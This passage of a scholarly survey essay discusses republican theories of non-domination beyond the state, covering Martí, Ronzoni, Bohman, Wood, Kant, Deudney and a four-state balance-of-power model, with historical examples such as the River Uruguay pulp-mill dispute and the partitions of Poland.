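These are good reasons for common rules, but not all of them involve domination in Pettit's sense. A government that handled an epidemic carelessly could do terrible harm abroad without intending to interfere in anyone's choices. Martí's case is stronger where powerful states and companies control others, as when rich countries' economic decisions restrict what poor countries' governments can do.

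Martí's republic would have a single set of institutions under a global constitution, with a separation of powers, checks and balances, and representatives who answer to individuals as well as to states. The constitution would limit the republic more tightly than most countries limit their own governments, and states would remain sovereign over a wide range of matters. A global court might be able to close a tax haven, for example, but have no power over how its schools were run. Martí values states and global institutions only as means of preventing domination, and would choose whichever arrangement does this best. He ranks his republic above a world of sovereign states, Pettit's law of peoples and the looser transnational democracy that James Bohman favours.

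Since Pettit's main objection to a world state is that it is infeasible, Martí can agree with him about the present and still ask what to work towards in the longer term. Other republicans have objections that would apply even if a world state were feasible. Miglino (2023), in *L'idea di stato globale nella filosofia politica democratico-repubblicana*, identifies three: people could not leave a global state, its citizens could not define themselves as a people if nobody were outside it, and it would be too big to be democratic. He finds problems in all three objections.

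The objection about leaving seems the most serious for republicans. A person fleeing persecution now has somewhere to run, at least in principle, and a state that wants to keep its people has some reason to treat them well. Under Martí's plan, people could still move between states, but they could not leave the global republic. The objection about size is weaker, because India holds competitive elections among some 1.4 billion people, though its national government can draw on a common citizenship and decades of shared politics.

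Meine (2021), in *Free states for free citizens!?*, looks for a position between the two camps. She agrees with the statists that democratic self-government needs bounded communities, but denies that these must all be states. She allows for several kinds of polity at different levels, each with its own citizens. This leaves room for a people without a state, which is hard to accommodate in the simpler versions of both views. But it requires rules about which polity decides what, and, as Levy objected to Young, these cannot be derived from non-domination alone.

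### Civic virtue and loyalty to states

Republicans have traditionally believed that good laws are not enough to keep people free, and that citizens also need civic virtue, the lasting disposition to watch their rulers and act for the common good. Costa defends this belief in *Civic Virtue in Non-ideal Republics*, arguing that neither laws nor social norms can reliably protect people from domination without civic virtue.

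Tóth (2025), in *Why Civic Republicanism Remains a Statist Theory*, argues that the parties to the dispute have paid too much attention to non-domination and too little to republican beliefs about virtue. These beliefs favour existing institutions for three reasons. First, republicans must prefer institutions with a record of producing good citizens over new ones without one. Second, they must build on whatever form of solidarity is strongest at the time, which was once loyalty to a city and is now loyalty to a state. Third, they have little to offer during a transition, because they cannot coherently support a stronger global authority until people's identification with humanity at least begins to outweigh their allegiance to states.

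Santander-Campos (2025), in *Lo común más allá del Estado*, thinks republican ideas can help build this identification. Cosmopolitans usually just assert that a global political community exists, he says, but a community cannot act unless its members think of themselves as one. Concern for the common good and the habit of civic virtue could help them do so. He does not want a global identity to replace the others, so a person could remain Catalan and Spanish and also accept responsibilities to people elsewhere. He would leave decisions at the level closest to citizens where possible, and spread the rest among many centres. This answers the fear that cosmopolitans would abolish smaller loyalties, but Tóth could still ask which loyalty would prevail when they conflicted.

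His argument works better as a warning about the order in which things must happen than as a defence of states. If people became loyal to a wider community, his first two reasons would in time favour that community instead, just as they once favoured cities. The argument also does not prove that states prevent domination well enough. A republican who thought states were failing to do so would have reason to try to change people's loyalties, however long it took.

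### Solidarity among peoples who keep their states

Ronzoni rejects a global republic, but her own plan also needs strong international institutions. In a 2017 paper she wrote of "three desiderata in tension" for such bodies, and the tension is visible in her later account. Global institutions must be strong enough to protect every people from domination, must not take over the powers of the states they protect, and must remain simple and transparent enough for citizens to know who decides what and to hold them to account.

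Corporation tax shows why these requirements conflict. States undercut one another's rates to attract companies, and an agency that could audit and penalise states might stop this. But an agency with that much power over national budgets would take over a central part of self-government. Dividing its powers among several bodies that check one another would leave few citizens able to follow what was happening. If states keep all the real power, the strongest can ignore the rules. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent. No agency could compel governments to apply this minimum, and in June 2025 the G7 group of rich countries agreed to exempt American-owned companies from the main rules after the United States threatened retaliatory taxes.

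Ronzoni's preferred arrangement is a demoicracy, a union of several peoples who govern together without becoming one people. Its members would jointly protect the freedom of each, and every citizen's main political home would remain her own country. This seems to require contradictory feelings, because people would have to work hard for a global cause whose whole purpose is to let them return to their separate politics.

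Ronzoni's answer depends on what solidarity is. The word comes from a Roman legal term for a joint debt for which each signer was liable in full. She therefore distinguishes solidarity from sympathy or charity. Sending blankets abroad after an earthquake is admirable charity, but striking workers show solidarity because they share a situation they can change only by acting together. Their motive is partly self-interest, and citizens of different countries could have the same motive if companies and investors were weakening all their governments.

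In 2017, researchers asked EU citizens to choose the image that best suited the Union from a common home, an apartment building, a courtyard and a sinking ship. The apartment building was the most popular by a decent margin. Ronzoni likes this image because the residents have separate homes but must act together if the roof leaks or a developer wants to knock the building down. The survey shows that people can grasp the idea of sharing a structure without sharing a home, but it provides little evidence of how much they would pay to repair it. Ronzoni also acknowledges that the EU's existing institutions may encourage more solidarity than people elsewhere could expect.

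She finds a closer precedent in the republican patriots of nineteenth-century Europe. Exiles from different countries shared ideas and methods and supported one another's uprisings, because the monarchies they opposed were also helping one another. Most of them wanted a republic in their own country, not a common European state. She adds that nationalist parties in Europe already coordinate their programmes across borders, and thinks left-wing parties and trade unions could do the same with better aims, for example by campaigning together for capital controls.

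These precedents show that such alliances can form, but a shared enemy no longer united the patriots once revolutions broke out in 1848. That July, the new German national assembly voted to take in much of Posen, a mainly Polish province, with the support of many German liberals who had cheered the Polish cause. Self-interest can divide peoples as well as unite them. A country that attracts companies with low taxes gains from the system that Ronzoni wants to end, and workers in two countries on the same supply chain may be competing for the same factory. Her account works best among countries that are losing from it in similar ways.

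### Where the two sides part

Statists and cosmopolitans agree that no person's domination counts for less because of where she lives. Some of their remaining disagreements are about facts.

The evidence is mixed on whether individuals are dominated abroad mainly because they are poor or because the rules around them are bad. In 2011 and 2012 a trial in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh gave the residents of several villages a small, unconditional monthly income. They tended to move from casual labour for others to working their own land or running small businesses, much as Lovett would predict. But in 2011 the United Arab Emirates made it easier for migrant workers to change employers when their contracts ended. The economists Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang (2016) found that this raised the earnings of migrants already in the country, without any cash transfer, but reduced demand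 for new ones. A study that compared equally poor workers under different labour laws, and equally protected workers with different incomes, would help show whether poverty or bad rules matter more.

It is also unclear how much equality democracy needs. Lovett grants for the sake of argument that citizens must be fairly equal to control their state, but he notes that republicans tend to quote Rousseau for this claim instead of giving evidence. Researchers could compare how far governments respond to poorer voters in more and less equal democracies. If well-designed institutions work despite large inequalities, statists lose their main reason for demanding much more equality at home than abroad. This would narrow the gap between the two duties by weakening the one at home, so it would not help the world's poor.

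The case for a global authority depends on whether states can solve common problems without one. Martí said that freely agreed coordination was impossible in most of the cases he discussed, but the record is more mixed. The Montreal Protocol, which states signed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, has eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals it covers. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer ones to comply. But substitutes for these chemicals were fairly cheap, and agreements on carbon emissions have achieved much less.

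Martí also thought that other countries could do nothing about bank secrecy in tax havens. In 2010, the year his paper appeared, the United States passed a law penalising foreign banks that did not report their American customers. Within about eight years, more than a hundred jurisdictions, including Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, were exchanging information on accounts. Martí was too pessimistic about results, but the change began with one strong state threatening the others. Republicans who dislike global government have to ask whether they prefer coercion of this kind.

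Tóth's argument raises the question of whether loyalty must come before institutions. The history of states suggests that it often comes later. An official French survey in 1863 found that about a quarter of the population spoke no French. Over the following decades, schools, conscription and railways did much to make these people feel French. A global authority might therefore win loyalty after it began to work. But the French state already had an army and tax collectors, and it punished children for speaking their own languages at school. A global republic that built loyalty by such methods would dominate the people it was meant to free. Cosmopolitans need examples of larger loyalties that grew without much coercion, and the European Union is the obvious place to look.

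Evidence cannot settle how much it matters that a people makes its own decisions. Ronzoni wants polities that can make different political choices, and she would limit global markets to keep those choices open. Martí values states only as far as they prevent domination. Suppose a well-constrained global republic protected individuals slightly better than a world of free states, but left each people with fewer important matters to decide. Martí would have to choose the republic. Ronzoni could reply that citizens with little left to decide would lose the habit of watching those in power, and that the extra protection would not last.

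## Democracy across borders as protection for individuals

The American philosopher James Bohman starts with individuals who live under powers that no single state controls, and asks what standing they need in order to have a say over those powers. He favours neither Ronzoni's proposal to keep each people's own state as its main political home nor Martí's proposal to place a single republic above them all.

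In *International regimes and democratic governance* (1999), Bohman pointed to the paradox that more countries at least claim to be democratic while globalisation reduces what even the best democratic government can decide. His fullest response was the book *Democracy across Borders* (2007), subtitled *From Dêmos to Dêmoi* (from one people to several). A journal held a symposium on the book in 2010, which Bohman opened with a summary, *Introducing democracy across borders* (2010), and closed with a reply to his critics.

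### Normative powers

A normative power is an ability to change what people must do, may do or are entitled to. Someone who makes a promise takes on a duty, a judge who grants a divorce ends the duties of a marriage, and a parliament can create a tax. These powers differ from mere force, since a thief can drive off in a car but cannot make himself its owner.

Bohman (2007), in *Democratizing the Transnational Polity*, takes up Henry Richardson's criticism of Pettit. Richardson thinks domination always involves a claim to change other people's rights and duties, which Pettit's definition leaves out. For Bohman, an agent dominates people if it can impose duties on them or alter their status and they have no effective way to influence or challenge it. His examples are fathers, kings and colonial administrators. He sides with Pettit against Lovett, since an administrator who keeps to published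 rules can still dominate the people he governs.

Taken strictly, Bohman's definition covers fewer cases than Pettit's. It leaves out a mugger, or a government that quietly threatens to stop buying a neighbour's fish, because neither claims to change anybody's duties. But in his reply to the symposium, Bohman counts many kinds of arbitrary interference as domination, including lopsided labour contracts. His account works best for domination by authorities, and Pettit's is still needed for plain threats.

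Bohman concentrates on authorities because governments now delegate so much to them. Governments appoint officials to international agencies much as a client hires a lawyer. If the client cannot follow what the lawyer is doing, the lawyer ends up deciding what the client wants, and Bohman thinks the same reversal happens in international finance and trade. Citizens are one step further removed from these agencies than their governments are, and he notes that the IMF and the World Bank have no mechanism for the public to influence their agendas.

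### The democratic minimum

In *The Democratic Minimum*, Bohman (2005) describes a democratic circle. Democracy can promote justice only if it is already fairly just, because people whom a system shuts out cannot use it to get in. He argues that the minimum standing they need to break this circle is the ability to start a joint deliberation. Citizens who have this democratic minimum can put a new item on the agenda and ask for changes to the rules of deliberation.

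Bohman takes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt the idea that freedom is the capacity to begin something. A kind master may ask his slaves for their opinions and even follow their advice, but they can answer only the questions he asks. Bohman also finds Rawls's decent societies inadequate, because the members they consult can argue only from the official idea of the common good and cannot question it.

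A democracy that reaches the minimum may still treat its own members or outsiders unjustly. The minimum also has material preconditions. Bohman says that extreme poverty has the same effect as tyranny, presumably because a person who spends every day looking for food cannot begin much else.

### A river with two banks

A dispute on the River Uruguay, which forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay, shows what Bohman's proposal would change. A 1975 treaty set up a joint commission, whose members the two governments appoint, and required each country to notify the commission of any works that might affect the water. In 2005 Uruguay let the Finnish company Botnia start building a large pulp mill near Fray Bentos without completing this procedure. Residents of Gualeguaychú, on the Argentine side, feared for their air, water and tourist trade. They could not vote in Uruguay, had no seat on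 the commission and, as individuals, could not sue in the International Court of Justice. Instead, they blocked a bridge between the two countries continuously from November 2006 to June 2010.

Argentina sued, and in 2010 the Court found that Uruguay had broken its duties to notify and negotiate. But it found no conclusive evidence of unlawful pollution, and the mill, which had been running since 2007, stayed open.

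Pettit's theory focuses on the two states, and its main concern would probably be Uruguay, which is much smaller. Bohman's focuses on the people of the two towns. The people of Gualeguaychú had to live with a decision that they had no standing to discuss before Uruguay made it. The people of Fray Bentos could say much the same about the blockade, which hurt their trade and which Argentine authorities did little to stop.

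If everyone concerned voted as a single people, Uruguayans would lose every vote on which the countries divided, because Argentina had about 40 million inhabitants and Uruguay little more than 3 million. A vote in the two towns alone would favour Gualeguaychú, which has more than three times as many people as Fray Bentos, and would leave out towns downstream and the Uruguayans who grow the trees. Any larger district would still leave neighbours outside it.

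Bohman finds the same regress in American cities, which have only the powers their states allow and suffer from decisions made in the suburbs. Merging city and suburbs into a region would help, but the region would then affect other regions. He therefore gives up the search for a people of the right size and tries to make the relations among many peoples democratic. Each people would have what the political scientist Robert Dahl called a "quasi-open agenda", on which members of other peoples can place items.

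Bohman has two rules for dividing power, according to Buckinx's review of the book, *Democracy Across Borders* (2009). Power should go down to the lowest possible level, but it should move up wherever the move increases citizens' normative powers. On the river, the result might look like this:

| Body | What it decides | Who can start a discussion there |
|---|---|---|
| Town councils | Land use, emergency plans | Residents of either town |
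| National governments | Tax, labour law, licences for mills | Their own citizens, and people across the river where the water is at stake |
| River commission | Limits on discharges, monitoring | Residents of both banks |
| Regional human rights court | Whether any of the other bodies has violated someone's rights | Any individual |

If two thousand people in Gualeguaychú petitioned the commission about the mill's sulphur emissions, it would have to hear both towns, decide and publish its reasons. If it refused, the petitioners could go to Uruguay's licensing authority, their own government or the court. They could also propose that the river towns elect some of the commission's members, which would change the rules as well as the policy. Uruguay would still license the mill, and Argentine voters would have no veto.

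Bohman calls such an arrangement non-hierarchical because the powers people hold at one level add to those they hold at another. His main existing model is the European Union, where people can claim human rights against both their own state and the Union.

These powers would be of little use to people who never heard of one another's complaints. Bohman relies on what he calls distributed publics, networks in which many separate audiences overlap, with no need for a newspaper or television channel that everybody follows. He expects less from non-governmental organisations acting alone, warning that poorer organisations come to answer to the richer ones that fund them and that powerful agencies can choose which groups they consult.

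### Does the argument lead to a world state?

Buckinx is puzzled that Bohman stops short of supporting a world state, since, unlike the statist republicans, he gives states no special value. His reason is that humanity is not one people. She answers that a world state could contain many peoples, as Belgium and Switzerland do, and could use the same rights of membership to check authority. She also thinks he relies too much on the internet and other informal public spheres, since only global institutions can reliably enforce human rights.

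In *Democracy across Borders*, Bohman argues that democracies have a duty to create "a republic of humanity", with some global institutions, such as the International Criminal Court, to which people abandoned by their own state can appeal simply as human beings. Hogan (2010), in *Agency, political economy, and the transnational democratic ideal*, asks whether this brings back, at the global level, the idea of a single people that Bohman wanted to avoid. He also asks what would happen if an environmental catastrophe required a global authority to override some peoples' democratic decisions, and whether Bohman objects to a world state in principle or only thinks it unlikely.

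Bohman objects in principle to a global authority that stands above all others and decides what people's rights mean in particular cases. A court in that position would be making law without the people's involvement, and a legislature would have no better democratic claim than the legislatures it overruled. This is a good argument against letting one body prevail on every subject, but a state need not work that way. In Belgium, federal laws and regional decrees have equal rank, and in October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, held up a trade agreement between the European Union and Canada for two weeks. A world state built like Belgium would look much like Bohman's federation.

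The regress that he finds among cities and regions also ends at the top, because a government of the whole world would have no neighbours to affect. In his reply, Bohman concedes that humanity can act as a people for particular purposes, as he thinks it already does through the International Criminal Court. He adds that a global democracy might be valuable for avoiding environmental destruction and the loss of human rights. This partly answers Hogan's question about catastrophe. It leaves open which body should have final authority when a global one and a national one both claim it, and the difference between a federation and a world state depends largely on that.

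### Starting a discussion and deciding the outcome

Another contributor to the symposium, who shares Bohman's belief in public deliberation, doubts that the right to start it gives people much control. Deliberation is not a way of making decisions. Public opinion matters in a democracy because governments that ignore it may lose the next election. Without that threat, people are only consulted, which Bohman himself thinks inadequate. To give them real control, someone has to specify who belongs to which body, who votes there and on what, and Bohman avoids these awkward choices by emphasizing a right that everyone can exercise anywhere.

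Bohman replies that he never meant the minimum to be sufficient. People also need what he calls decisional status, a real share in the decision, which he thinks they gain by using the power to begin. He adds that a vote without that power can be worthless. The subjects of an enlightened despot could vote among candidates picked for them, as Soviet citizens did, and still control nothing.

He is right about the despot, but this shows only that people need both the power to raise an issue and the power to vote on it. The River Uruguay dispute suggests that the vote, or something equally binding, cannot be left for later. The people of Gualeguaychú started one of the most prominent environmental debates in South America, but the mill opened anyway. In Switzerland, by contrast, any 100,000 voters can force a binding national vote on a change to the constitution.

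Bohman's reply also mentions the movement against the slave trade, which began as a public campaign across borders. In 1792 about 390,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the trade. Parliament abolished it in 1807, using its authority over British ships. The enslaved Africans, whom the trade harmed most, had no standing to petition Parliament, although freed men such as Olaudah Equiano joined the campaign. The example shows that public argument can precede and create new rules, but the enslaved still depended on the conscience of a foreign legislature, a condition that Bohman's theory is meant to end.

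### Who answers for the result

Suppose fish start dying below the mill. The commission blames the ministry that issued the licence. The ministry says the mill kept within the commission's limits, the company says it obeyed them both, and the court finds that nobody's rights were violated. All four could be telling the truth. Buckinx points out that Bohman's federation, like a world state, risks unaccountable authority. The case also illustrates the tension Ronzoni sees between dividing power and keeping institutions simple enough for citizens to follow.

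In reply to the symposium, Bohman calls full popular control a fiction even within states. Voters have little say over many of the agencies that govern them, constitutions deliberately divide authority, and no national electorate controls what other countries do to it. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares his federation with an ideal state. But voters in a state can at least remove the government that appointed a bad regulator, and the people on the river would need some equivalent. The rules could name, for every decision, one body that must answer a petition by a fixed date and can be overruled if it does not. This would concentrate some of the authority Bohman wants to spread, though only one decision at a time.

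Companies can also use an open agenda. Botnia could afford to argue for years in all four of the bodies in the table, while a fisherman might manage one hearing. Bohman recognises that the world's poorest people lack the standing to face global companies in international civil society. Public funding for petitioners would help. Hogan doubts that new forums are enough when workers in poor and rich countries must compete for the same jobs, and he asks whether Bohman's ideal requires democracy inside firms. Bohman answers that governments built the global market through treaties and agencies, so citizens could also rebuild it through institutions, with the help of protest and collective action.

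All this requires states to open their agendas to foreigners, and Bohman counts democratic states that pool their powers among the main agents of change. Following Diderot and Kant, he argues that they have their own reason to do so, because a republic that dominates others abroad loses its own freedom, much as in Armitage's republican dilemma. But fear of this loss does not reliably restrain states. Britain, for example, gave the vote to millions more of its citizens in 1867 and 1884, while its empire was still growing.

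## Whether states can be free without a world government

Fear of losing their own freedom did not stop British voters from ruling other peoples, and those peoples had no peaceful way to check them. Within a country, republicans want courts and police that are stronger than any private person and that the citizens jointly control, so that the weak don't have to rely on the conscience of the strong. No such courts or police exist above states, and some philosophers conclude that no state can be free until they do.

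### The sceptical argument

The sceptic starts from the republican premise that, because people differ in strength, only a common power stronger than any of them can secure their freedom. States also differ in strength but have no common power over them, so every state is at the mercy of any stronger one that can reach it, however well the stronger one behaves. Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), had already described life without common laws as a state of war even when nobody is fighting, because the threat of fighting never goes away.

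Smith (2013), in *A Leap into Darkness*, extends this scepticism to the remedies. He argues that a league of the kind Kant proposed, Rawls's society of peoples, a world state, and networks of international agencies would each either leave domination in place or damage the just relations that citizens of legitimate states already have with one another. He concludes that reformers may have to do wrong and hope that success will justify it. Republicans have reason to resist this conclusion, since the people wronged would have no control over those reforming the world on their behalf.

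One of Smith's own examples suggests a weakness in the sceptical argument. A community sleeps each night in a fortified building, and a man in a sealed office has to press a button every morning to let people out. He always does, but the residents still depend on his whim. If they could vote to replace him, they would be much freer, though he would have the same button. They would not need anyone more powerful to control him, because they could do it themselves. Citizens are in much the same position with their state, which has no police above it either. Pettit thinks they control it partly by being ready to resist it. If that can work, weaker states might be able to control a stronger one in a similar way.

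### Wood's dilemma

In *Republican International Relations*, Wood (2015) uses the sceptical argument to make a case for world government. He takes from Pettit two ways of ending a person's domination. Under "reciprocal power", the weaker party gets the means to defend itself. Under "constitutional provision", an authority protects the weaker party and answers to it. Wood argues that for states this means either making them all about equally powerful or bringing them all under a global sovereign.

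Wood first considers whether states could become equal in defence alone. Around 1700 the Scottish politician Andrew Fletcher suggested that forts in passes could protect a country without equipping it for conquest. Wood doubts that modern weapons allow defence to be separated from attack in this way. States would still have tanks, aircraft and ships, and secure borders might free them to send these abroad. Research on defending computer networks is just as useful for attacking them. If war became more likely, domination would increase, because few people hold more arbitrary power than soldiers fighting in other people's villages.

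Forts also don't protect against economic pressure. A large country could still threaten an embargo or withhold investment, and companies could still play small countries off against one another. To remove these advantages, someone would have to break up the larger countries, whose citizens might want to keep them. This would dominate whole peoples, even if the aim were to make them free. Those citizens could have a say in the division only if some institution gave it to them, and then states would no longer be relying on equal power alone.

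These are good reasons to reject equality between every pair of states, but a weak state does not have to match a strong one by itself if others will reliably support it. Wood says little about how states could act together without a world government.

Wood's global sovereign would have few tasks. It would give every state the same sovereign liberties and enforce them, and it would tax its members to keep the poorest from becoming so desperate that others could exploit them. Domestic policy would stay with the members, who could challenge the sovereign's decisions through courts, protest, the press and official watchdogs. Wood suggests starting with countries that already trust one another, such as the members of NATO. They would save money by pooling their forces, and small neighbours would then join to gain a say in the decisions of the large power next door.

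The neighbours would be joining because they faced a new power they did not control, which is uncomfortable for a republican. Wood admits in a note that domination might increase at first, but he thinks this would pass as long as anyone could join.

A larger difficulty is that the members would hand over command of their armed forces. Courts and newspapers can restrain a government inclined to obey the law, but Pettit also wants citizens to be able to resist one that is not. States without armies of their own would find it hard to resist the body that now commanded those forces. If they kept enough force to resist it, some would also have enough to threaten their neighbours.

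### Kant's league without coercive power

Kant thought that reason required states to do as individuals had done, giving up their lawless freedom and forming a state of nations that would eventually include everyone. Because states did not want this, he proposed a "negative surrogate", a voluntary league whose members would keep the peace and protect one another's freedom without submitting to enforceable common laws. The league would spread gradually from a first powerful republic, but war might break out again at any time.

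Many readers take Kant's proposal of a voluntary league of states as a retreat from principle to what was realistic. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that Kant kept the ideal of a world federation with coercive powers and rejected only the use of force to create it. On Kant's view, individuals without a state may force one another into one, because even a despotic legal order is better than none. But states already have legal orders. If the strongest state could compel the rest to join a federation, it would set the terms, and it might destroy self-government where it already existed. Even people who want to be rid of a dictator may not want to join the federation that offers to remove him.

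Kleingeld's reading brings Kant's position close to republicanism, since it concerns who decides as well as how good the result is. It also counts against a shortcut to a world state that some of Kant's critics recommend. The philosopher Thomas Carson suggested that the great powers could agree on a world state and compel everyone else to join, which would mean conquering weak states in order to protect them.

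The German writer Friedrich Gentz objected to such a league in 1800, arguing that a free treaty lasts only while no signatory has both the will and the power to break it, and that there would then be peace without the treaty too. Kleingeld replies that a league provides permanent channels for mediation, which quarrelling states might not otherwise seek. A fair assessment would count the wars a league prevented or shortened as well as those it failed to stop. Periods of peace would also give states time and money for reforms at home, and Kant expected these reforms to make a voluntary federation possible.

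Her reply works if the aim is to reduce war. Wood's criticism is harder to answer because he supposes that the league has already succeeded, with all states belonging to it, believing in republican principles and living up to them. States may still leave when they like, and no member may coerce another, so each depends on the others' continuing goodwill. Wood compares them to a slave whose master gives him a great deal of latitude.

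The comparison goes too far when Wood objects that the league offers no guarantee, since national laws offer none either. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, say that total protection is impossible and ask instead for arrangements that make interference as unlikely as possible, even if the powerful party wants to interfere. A league gives some protection of this kind if its members have agreed what counts as an attack and meet often enough to organise a response. Kant's version gives little, because its members accept no duty that others can enforce.

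### Deudney's mutual restraint

The American political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks there is a third kind of order besides independent states and a single sovereign. His 1995 article *The Philadelphian system* calls it negarchy. In anarchy, nobody has authority over the parties, and in hierarchy, some are subordinate to others. In a negarchy, according to a review for the Carnegie Council, order depends in large part on restraints that the parties place on one another. The aim is to protect people both from attack by other states and from despotism at home, since a remedy for either danger can make the other worse.

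Deudney's example is the American union between 1787 and 1861. Its federal government could tax and make laws, but it had no monopoly of legitimate force. In 1788 James Madison estimated that the largest army it could support, perhaps 30,000 men, would face state militias of nearly half a million. The states were therefore much stronger than the federal government if they acted together, but a single state was in a weaker position. When South Carolina declared federal tariffs void in 1832, no other state joined it. Congress authorised the use of force but also lowered the tariff, and South Carolina backed down.

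This arrangement answers the worry about Wood's sovereign, since members who keep most of the force can resist a government that oppresses them. But the southern states used the same protection to keep millions of people in slavery. When they feared losing control of the union, they left it, which led to a war that killed more than 600,000 people. Favourable conditions also helped the union, including a shared language and an ocean between it and the European powers. Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, reject the idea that the system could work internationally.

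Deudney nevertheless came to think the whole world needed something like it. According to Princeton University Press's summary of his 2007 book, *Bounding Power*, changing technology has enlarged the area in which people need protection from both anarchy and hierarchy, and political liberty now depends on mutually restraining world government. He and Wood therefore both want a government above states, but Deudney emphasizes keeping it weak enough for its members to restrain.

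### A world of four states

Without a world government, weaker states have to restrain the stronger ones themselves. This is the old idea of the balance of power, in which states form alliances to keep any one of them from controlling the rest. Pettit's blocs apply the same idea to trade and diplomacy.

Suppose the world has four states, with the shares of total capability shown below. Capability includes everything a state can use to force others to do what it wants. Suppose also, for simplicity, that allies can combine their shares and that the larger side gets its way.

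| State | Its share | Strongest single rival | All three others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 | 60 |
| B | 25 | 40 | 75 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 15 | 40 | 85 |

Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, have 40, 25, 20 and 15 units of power. A is stronger than each of the others, so it could dominate all of them if they formed no alliances. Together, the other three have 60 against A's 40. If B stays out, C and D have only 35, and if C stays neutral, B and D only equal A. If any of the three joins A, A's side wins, since even with D it would have 55 against 45. A's best policy is therefore to win over one of its rivals, and a bloc that wants to restrain A has to prevent this.

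The same arithmetic is much worse for D, which has 15 against the others' combined 85. If A and B agree to divide it, C cannot save it. Something like this happened to Poland. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of its territory, partly to avoid upsetting the balance among themselves. They took the rest in two further partitions that left the balance of power among the three intact, and there was no Polish state from 1795 until 1918.

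Now suppose the shares are 70, 12, 10 and 8. The three weaker states have only 30 between them, so no bloc can balance the strongest. This is true whenever one state has more than half of the total, however loyal the others are to one another.

The calculation is too pessimistic where defending is easier than attacking. If a unit of capability were worth three times as much in defence, the three weak states in this second world would count for 90 against 70, as long as each helped to defend the others. In the first world, D could hold off A alone, with 45 against 40, but not all three rivals together. This advantage applies mainly to invasion. A small country cannot defend itself in the same way against losing its largest export market, so the unadjusted totals are a better guide to economic pressure.

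### Simpson's coalition objection

The table presents a problem for republican theory itself. Because states can combine, they can form the bloc that frees B, C and D from A, but also the coalition that leaves D facing 85. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues against Pettit, as Kolodny also does, that a people strong enough to check its government would be strong enough to dominate any of its members.

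Simpson argues from an example of three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two are. In one version, one master is eager to interfere and the other two refuse to help, while in the other, all three are benevolent. Simpson thinks the slave is dominated in both versions, because he has reason to stay on good terms with the masters. His test for whether a group has power over someone is to imagine all its members deciding to act together while everybody else's wishes stayed the same. If they would succeed in interfering with that person, they already have the power. On this test, even kings and generals are unfree. Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on other people's civic virtue, much as Rawls relied on the good character of peoples.

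Some state is dominated whether or not possible coalitions between states count. If they count, the coalition of 60 can check A, but it also dominates A, and the coalition of 85 dominates D. If they do not count, D is safe from the coalition of 85, but nothing checks A.

Lovett and Pettit give much the same answer that Pettit later gave Kolodny, but they specify what people need before they have a power to interfere together. Suppose a woman runs through a park every evening, and any two of the people living nearby could overpower her. Even if two of them wanted to, they would need to know this about each other and share a plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, looking for a partner in such an attack would carry considerable risk. Until these conditions hold, the two neighbours are only a potential team and do not dominate her. If the conditions hold and the neighbours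 lack only the wish to attack, they are what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team, and they dominate her even if they never act.

Like Pettit's drivers, a people can be a capable team for one purpose and not for another. In a good democracy, citizens can expect others to join them in protesting against a government that breaks the constitution, but to object if they propose attacking a neighbouring state.

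The reply has the same drawback as Pettit's answer to Kolodny, because it makes domination depend on what people know and expect of one another. Dowding had already concluded in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem* (2011) that one cannot tell who is free by looking at institutions alone.

### Whether the reply holds among states

The barriers that protect the runner are much lower between states. There are fewer than two hundred states, and their ambassadors, intelligence services and military staffs learn what other governments want and plan how to respond. A government can secretly ask another to join it against a third, and no police force will punish it for asking, so potential partners can become actual ones very quickly.

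Germany and the Soviet Union had denounced each other for years when they signed a pact in August 1939, with a secret protocol that divided Poland between them. Poland had relied on their hostility. Germany invaded on 1 September and the Soviet Union on 17 September. Britain and France, which had promised to help Poland, declared war on Germany but could not save it.

Lovett and Pettit concede that some potential teams are so close to meeting the conditions for acting that their possible victims are rational to fear them. They regard these victims as at risk of domination but not yet dominated. The distinction is sound, and it matters for individuals, most of whom are rarely in this position. A small state with two powerful neighbours, however, may be in it all the time. Its ministers will choose their words carefully whether the neighbours already have power over them or could acquire it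 within a month, so the state would fail Pettit's straight-talk test in both cases.

A weak state's neighbours sometimes already have the ability to act together against it. In 2014 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain withdrew their ambassadors from Qatar over its foreign policy. After that, the three knew one another's wishes and had a method they could use again, so they were close to being a capable team even while they left Qatar alone. In June 2017 they and Egypt cut their links with Qatar and closed their borders and airspace to it. But Turkey and Iran quickly sent food, and Turkey sent more troops. Qatar refused the four countries' demands, which included closing the broadcaster Al Jazeera, and still had not met them when the blockade ended in January 2021. Low barriers to cooperation can therefore help a weak state find protectors as well as help its enemies act together.

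D's protection therefore comes from an arrangement that makes it easy for others to combine in its defence and hard for them to combine against it. Citizens who resist their government can rely on norms of this kind, and international law has some too. Governments know from the ban on conquest which side to join, and the ban helped to assemble a large coalition within months of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. But armies that have trained together for defence can also attack together, as NATO did in Yugoslavia in 1999.

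Rules inside an alliance can give weaker states more protection. NATO decides by consensus, so it cannot act against a member without that member's agreement. Iceland, which has no army, also used its membership as leverage against Britain, a much stronger ally, in a 1976 fishing dispute. It threatened to close the NATO base at Keflavík, and Britain accepted most of its claims within months. This protected Iceland, but the protection depended on the base being valuable to others. A veto also cannot stop the other members from acting together outside the alliance.

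### How much freedom each arrangement can give

In a world where states A, B, C and D hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent of total power, temporary blocs would make it hard for A to dominate B or C, though C's security would depend on B. D would have little protection beyond its rivals' distrust of one another. A league like Kant's would make every state slightly more secure, mostly by making attacks easier to condemn and responses easier to organise. It would probably have the least effect on the economic threats that governments find easiest to make.

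A standing alliance that includes D, gives it a veto and commits the others to defend it would do much better. D could then speak frankly on most military matters, as long as the others believed that the commitment would survive a change of government. D would need similar commitments on trade to have comparable freedom there.

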